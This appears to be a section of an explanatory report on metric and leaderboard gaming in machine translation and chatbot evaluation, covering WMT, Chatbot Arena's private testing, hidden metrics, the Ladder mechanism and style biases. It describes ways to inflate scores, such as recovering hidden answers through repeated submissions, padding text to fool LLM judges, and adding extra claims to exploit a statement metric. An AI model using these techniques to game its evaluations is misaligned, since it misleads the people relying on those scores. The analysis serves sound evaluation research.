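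Errors in the automatic ranking could also affect the official results, because the ranking helped decide which systems people rated. For Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT came 22nd of 37 in the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues, and got human ratings because some places were reserved for constrained systems. Human raters put it seventh, with a score of 51.9, far above the automatic winner. Five systems just above it in the automatic ranking got no human ratings, so their AUTORANK became their official result, though some of them may have been good.

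WMT dropped both the automatic selection and the preliminary automatic ranking for 2026 (WMT, 2026). The new rules let the organisers leave out obviously broken systems, and also the worst unconstrained systems if far too many teams entered. In March, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) invited entries for up to 20 language pairs. The final list had 23, compared with 16 human-rated pairs in 2025.

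Rating more systems in more languages is feasible only if some systems need fewer ratings. The organisers planned to use dynamic sampling, which adjusts the number of ratings each system gets during the evaluation. This makes sense because large differences take fewer ratings to detect. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 ratings per system separate two systems that differ by 20 points as clearly as 1,600 per system separate two that differ by 2. A clearly weak system can therefore be ranked reliably with few ratings, which leaves more for systems of similar quality. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also addresses how to allocate a limited evaluation budget.

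The second change was contrastive evaluation, in which an annotator rates several translations of the same text together, as in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). A stricter annotator gives all of these translations lower scores, so strictness has less effect on their order. Contrastive evaluation does not remove preferences that most annotators share, such as a liking for fluent text.

The organisers presented the findings, titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", at the conference on 28–29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the paper first on the programme. There was no official automatic ranking beforehand, so no team could advertise first place in one while the human evaluation was still under way.

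The new rules affect how the organisers use metrics, but teams can still use metrics to build their systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes LLM judges that choose the better of two candidate translations, with instructions to ignore their order and length. WMT also recommended that participants start from the previous year's constrained systems and offered a tutorial on adapting Hunyuan. A team that adapted Hunyuan would start with a strong model, along with any tendencies it had learned from xCOMET and the DeepSeek judge.

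## Do new test data, hidden metrics or harder-to-manipulate metrics stop gaming?

WMT's organisers collected new texts for the 2025 competition, but AUTORANK still overrated a system trained on metrics like theirs. New texts prevent a system from repeating memorised translations, but a metric that overrates a certain style in last year's news will overrate it in this year's too.

### Fresh test items

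Memorisation inflates a score differently from metric gaming. A memorised summary may be excellent and deserve a high score, but that score does not show how well the system summarises other articles. Researchers can measure this inflation by writing new test items in the same way as the old ones and comparing the same systems' scores on both.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, which would lower every model's score. Memorisation should instead cause a drop mostly in models that have seen the old items. Hugh Zhang and colleagues found signs of memorisation in 2024, when they wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of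 school arithmetic problems. Some language models lost up to 8 percentage points, and models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more. The strongest models lost little or nothing.

New test items offer less protection when they resemble the old ones. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, gets new items every day. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the votes determine each model's Arena score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

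"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that the prompts on Chatbot Arena change slowly. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but many prompts recur. In 197,217 conversations that Cohere's models received over about six months, removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20% of the prompts on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

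Singh and colleagues tested whether training on old Arena prompts helps a model with new ones. They trained three copies of a small language model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
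|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving the exam results. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore does not show how many points a model would gain on the real leaderboard. It also does not show how much of the gain came from learning to please the judge and how much from learning to answer the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would be a real improvement for them.

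Developers do not share any such advantage equally. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it, but a company whose model is hosted by someone else could request only 20% of its data. In July 2025 the operators strengthened a filter that limits how often the most common prompts count and removes about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This reduces the reward for preparing for popular prompts but does not give smaller developers more data.

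Constantly renewing a benchmark also makes it harder to compare models tested at different times. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. They also simulated four models answering two kinds of prompt, the second of which became more common over time. Retiring one model before this change altered the ranking of the others, because its old results came from prompts that no longer represented the test.

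### Hidden metrics and repeated submissions

Developers cannot train on a metric or use it to rerank outputs unless they can compute it, so hiding a metric blocks the most direct form of gaming. GEM's organisers planned to withhold metrics for this reason, but apparently never published a result. Hiding a metric is still an imperfect defence, because the metric may resemble a public one and its scores reveal something about it.

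If a hidden metric shares errors with a public one, gaming the public metric raises both scores. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, tuning a translation system to COMET also raised its CometKiwi score, which would have happened even if CometKiwi had been secret. Similar methods are also used for both evaluation and training. Gehrmann notes that versions of MetaMetrics, which learns how to weight existing metrics, scored highly both at WMT and on a leaderboard for reward models. A hidden metric may therefore closely resemble the reward a team used in training.

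Repeated submissions can reveal hidden answers even to a team that knows nothing about the task. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers, and a team submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set scores about 50%, some slightly higher and some slightly lower by luck. The team reverses all the guesses in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote over the 100 sets. The combined answers will be about 60% correct on this test, or about 69% with 400 sets, but still 50% on new questions.

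Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, explains why ordinary confidence intervals fail here. They assume that the system does not depend on the test data, but a team that uses earlier scores to choose its next submission makes it depend on them. To limit this, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. Let R be the team's best displayed score, s the new submission's score and η a fixed step. If s is higher than R + η, the leaderboard displays s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps displaying R. With a step of one point, a team would see this:

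| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 71 |

The team cannot tell that its second version beat its third, so it cannot build on small differences that may be luck. In the example with random guesses, a five-point step would hide nearly all the useful information, because a set of guesses would rarely score above 55%. But a large step also hides small, real improvements.

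Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error of the displayed best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. With 1,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 12%. The method also worked well on real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website.

The Ladder still has weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the best score so far, which the Ladder has to reveal. It also proposes a modified Ladder that did better in the paper's experiments. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to a team with many accounts.

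The Ladder protects against lucky gains but not against bias in the metric, which is the larger problem for text generation. A team can submit the same summaries with and without extra detail to find out whether a hidden metric rewards length. If it does, the longer version may score several points higher, and the Ladder will correctly report the gain. Organisers can make this harder by allowing very few submissions or by releasing scores only after the competition.

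Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check an evaluation. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that hide some or all of their process. It warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, even though no one publishes the next day's prompts.

### Metrics designed to resist manipulation

Another approach is to make a metric that developers gain little by manipulating, even if they know how it works. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, propose three tests for metrics that use references:

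- **Agreement with people.** Scores should correlate with human ratings of ordinary texts.
- **Sensitivity to lost information.** The score should fall when someone damages the content, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing a review's verdict.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** The score should not rise when someone changes the style without adding information, for example by rephrasing a text, adding empty sentences or making every claim more extreme.

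Their own metrics estimate mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. Let X be a system's text, Y a reference for the same task, and σ any rewriting that uses no new information about the reference. A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Padding or rephrasing a text therefore cannot increase its true mutual information with the reference. Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for real texts, so the metrics estimate it.

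An older metric, also called GEM but unrelated to the benchmark, calculates log p(y|x) − log p(y), which is how much the system's text x raises the log probability that a language model assigns to the reference y. Xu and colleagues get better results with a method that needs only yes/no answers from a language model. The model splits the reference into single statements and labels each one as supported or not supported by the system's text. It then checks the same text against references from unrelated tasks. The score is the share of statements supported in the correct reference minus the share supported in the unrelated ones.

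For example, the reference "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" contains three statements: the council approved a bridge, the bridge is new, and the decision came on Monday. The true summary "Councillors voted on Monday to build another bridge" supports all three, so it scores 1 if it supports nothing in the unrelated references. The false summary, in which the council rejects the bridge, supports only two and scores 0.67. ROUGE-1 ranked the false summary higher. Adding "This is an important development" would not raise either score, because a sentence vague enough to fit any story also fits the unrelated references.

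Xu and colleagues applied the tests to seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A metric failed a test of lost information if its average score did not fall significantly, and it failed a manipulation test if its score rose significantly. The table shows each metric's correlation with human ratings on three of the datasets and its number of failures across all seven.

| Metric | Student reviews | News summaries | Medical answers | Lost-information failures (of 37) | Manipulation failures (of 30) |
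|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, word probabilities | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, statements | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

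The LLM judges agreed best with people, but simple changes in style raised their scores in most of the tests. The statement metric had no manipulation failures and the fewest lost-information failures. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the statements, and the same model failed 20 manipulation tests when it scored texts directly, so the improvement comes from the method, not a better model.

A metric that gave every text the same score would never fail a manipulation test, so resisting manipulation is not enough by itself. The whole-text version is somewhat close to such a metric, since it missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. The statement metric avoids that problem, but its correlation with human ratings of summaries is less than half that of the best judge, so it would work better as a check on an LLM judge than as a replacement.

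Some of the judges' failures may also be reasonable responses to better texts. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote medical answers from limited information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original answers. The test treats the new answers as less informative, but the originals also came from automatic systems, and some of the new answers may have been better. Rephrasing can make a text clearer, which readers value even though it adds no information.

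The theoretical guarantee is weaker for estimated mutual information than for the true value. If the average estimate is within ε of the true value for every rewriting, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε. But a developer who optimises the metric will look for unusual texts on which the estimate is far off. Xu and colleagues tested only six fixed manipulations and recommend that future tests let an adversary search for new ones.

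Such an adversary could try to exploit the statement metric, which checks whether the system's text supports the reference's statements but not whether the reference supports the text's statements. The adversary could add many plausible claims about the same story to a summary, hoping that some match, and the false ones would not lower the score unless they fit unrelated references. The guarantee also depends on the developer not having seen the reference, so even a perfect mutual-information metric would need fresh test items.

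### Human votes as the standard

Defences against metric gaming usually rely on human judgement as the standard of quality. Chatbot Arena uses human votes directly, but developers can game the votes too. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

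Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Developers did not have to publish every result, so they could test many variants and release the one with the highest score. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

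How much testing several variants raises a score depends on how different the variants are. In simulations, Singh and colleagues report gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the variants are equally good. A score based on 3,000 votes against similar opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high by luck. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires real differences between them, with a standard deviation of about 27 points.

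Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. As LMArena points out, the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. A developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

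New votes after a model's release gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because voters really prefer the chosen variant. LMArena considers helping developers find such variants part of a good benchmark's purpose. This caused difficulty with Llama 4, when LMArena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also criticised LMArena's response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for not addressing the unpublished scores, which would help readers judge how well a company builds models.

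The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. The table compares their five recommendations with the 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and its later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

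| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test score | Arena shares the results privately with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit except capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
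| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's main change to private testing is that, since September 2025, it has labeled the score of an anonymously tested model "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its release. The label warns readers about luck in the early votes but does not show how many variants the developer tried. That month, Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

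### Length, formatting and tone

If voters prefer an answer for its style, a developer can raise its score without improving the content. The group that started Chatbot Arena measured this in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The feature for length starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

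so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The calculation then estimates each model's strength and the effect of each feature together.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the other two features. One unit of extra length on the normalised scale raised the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

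*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the style corrections. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure does not control for which models wrote them. In the full calculation, the effects of tone were small compared with that of length. The experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking after these corrections, which suggests that style accounted for part of its success.

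LLM judges need similar corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an LLM judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, but the human votes behind that ranking also favour long answers. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges prioritise style over factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* found that reward models can develop a significant preference for a particular format when less than 1% of their training data is biased.

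Statistical controls have two main limits. First, they rely on observed votes, and good answers may be longer because they explain more. LMSYS acknowledges that removing the whole effect of length can therefore penalise useful detail. An experiment that varied only the length would better separate its effect from that of useful detail. Second, a correction covers only the features included in it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time, because people may prefer a faster model. When Arena began collecting votes in a new way in 2026, it found that voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added both biases to its calculation in May. In 2025, it had turned off the style correction for models that search the web because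 style affected those votes differently.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately significantly improved the ratings of LLM judges, particularly on factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers. WMT annotators mark errors before scoring, which takes longer than voting but makes them look for mistakes first.
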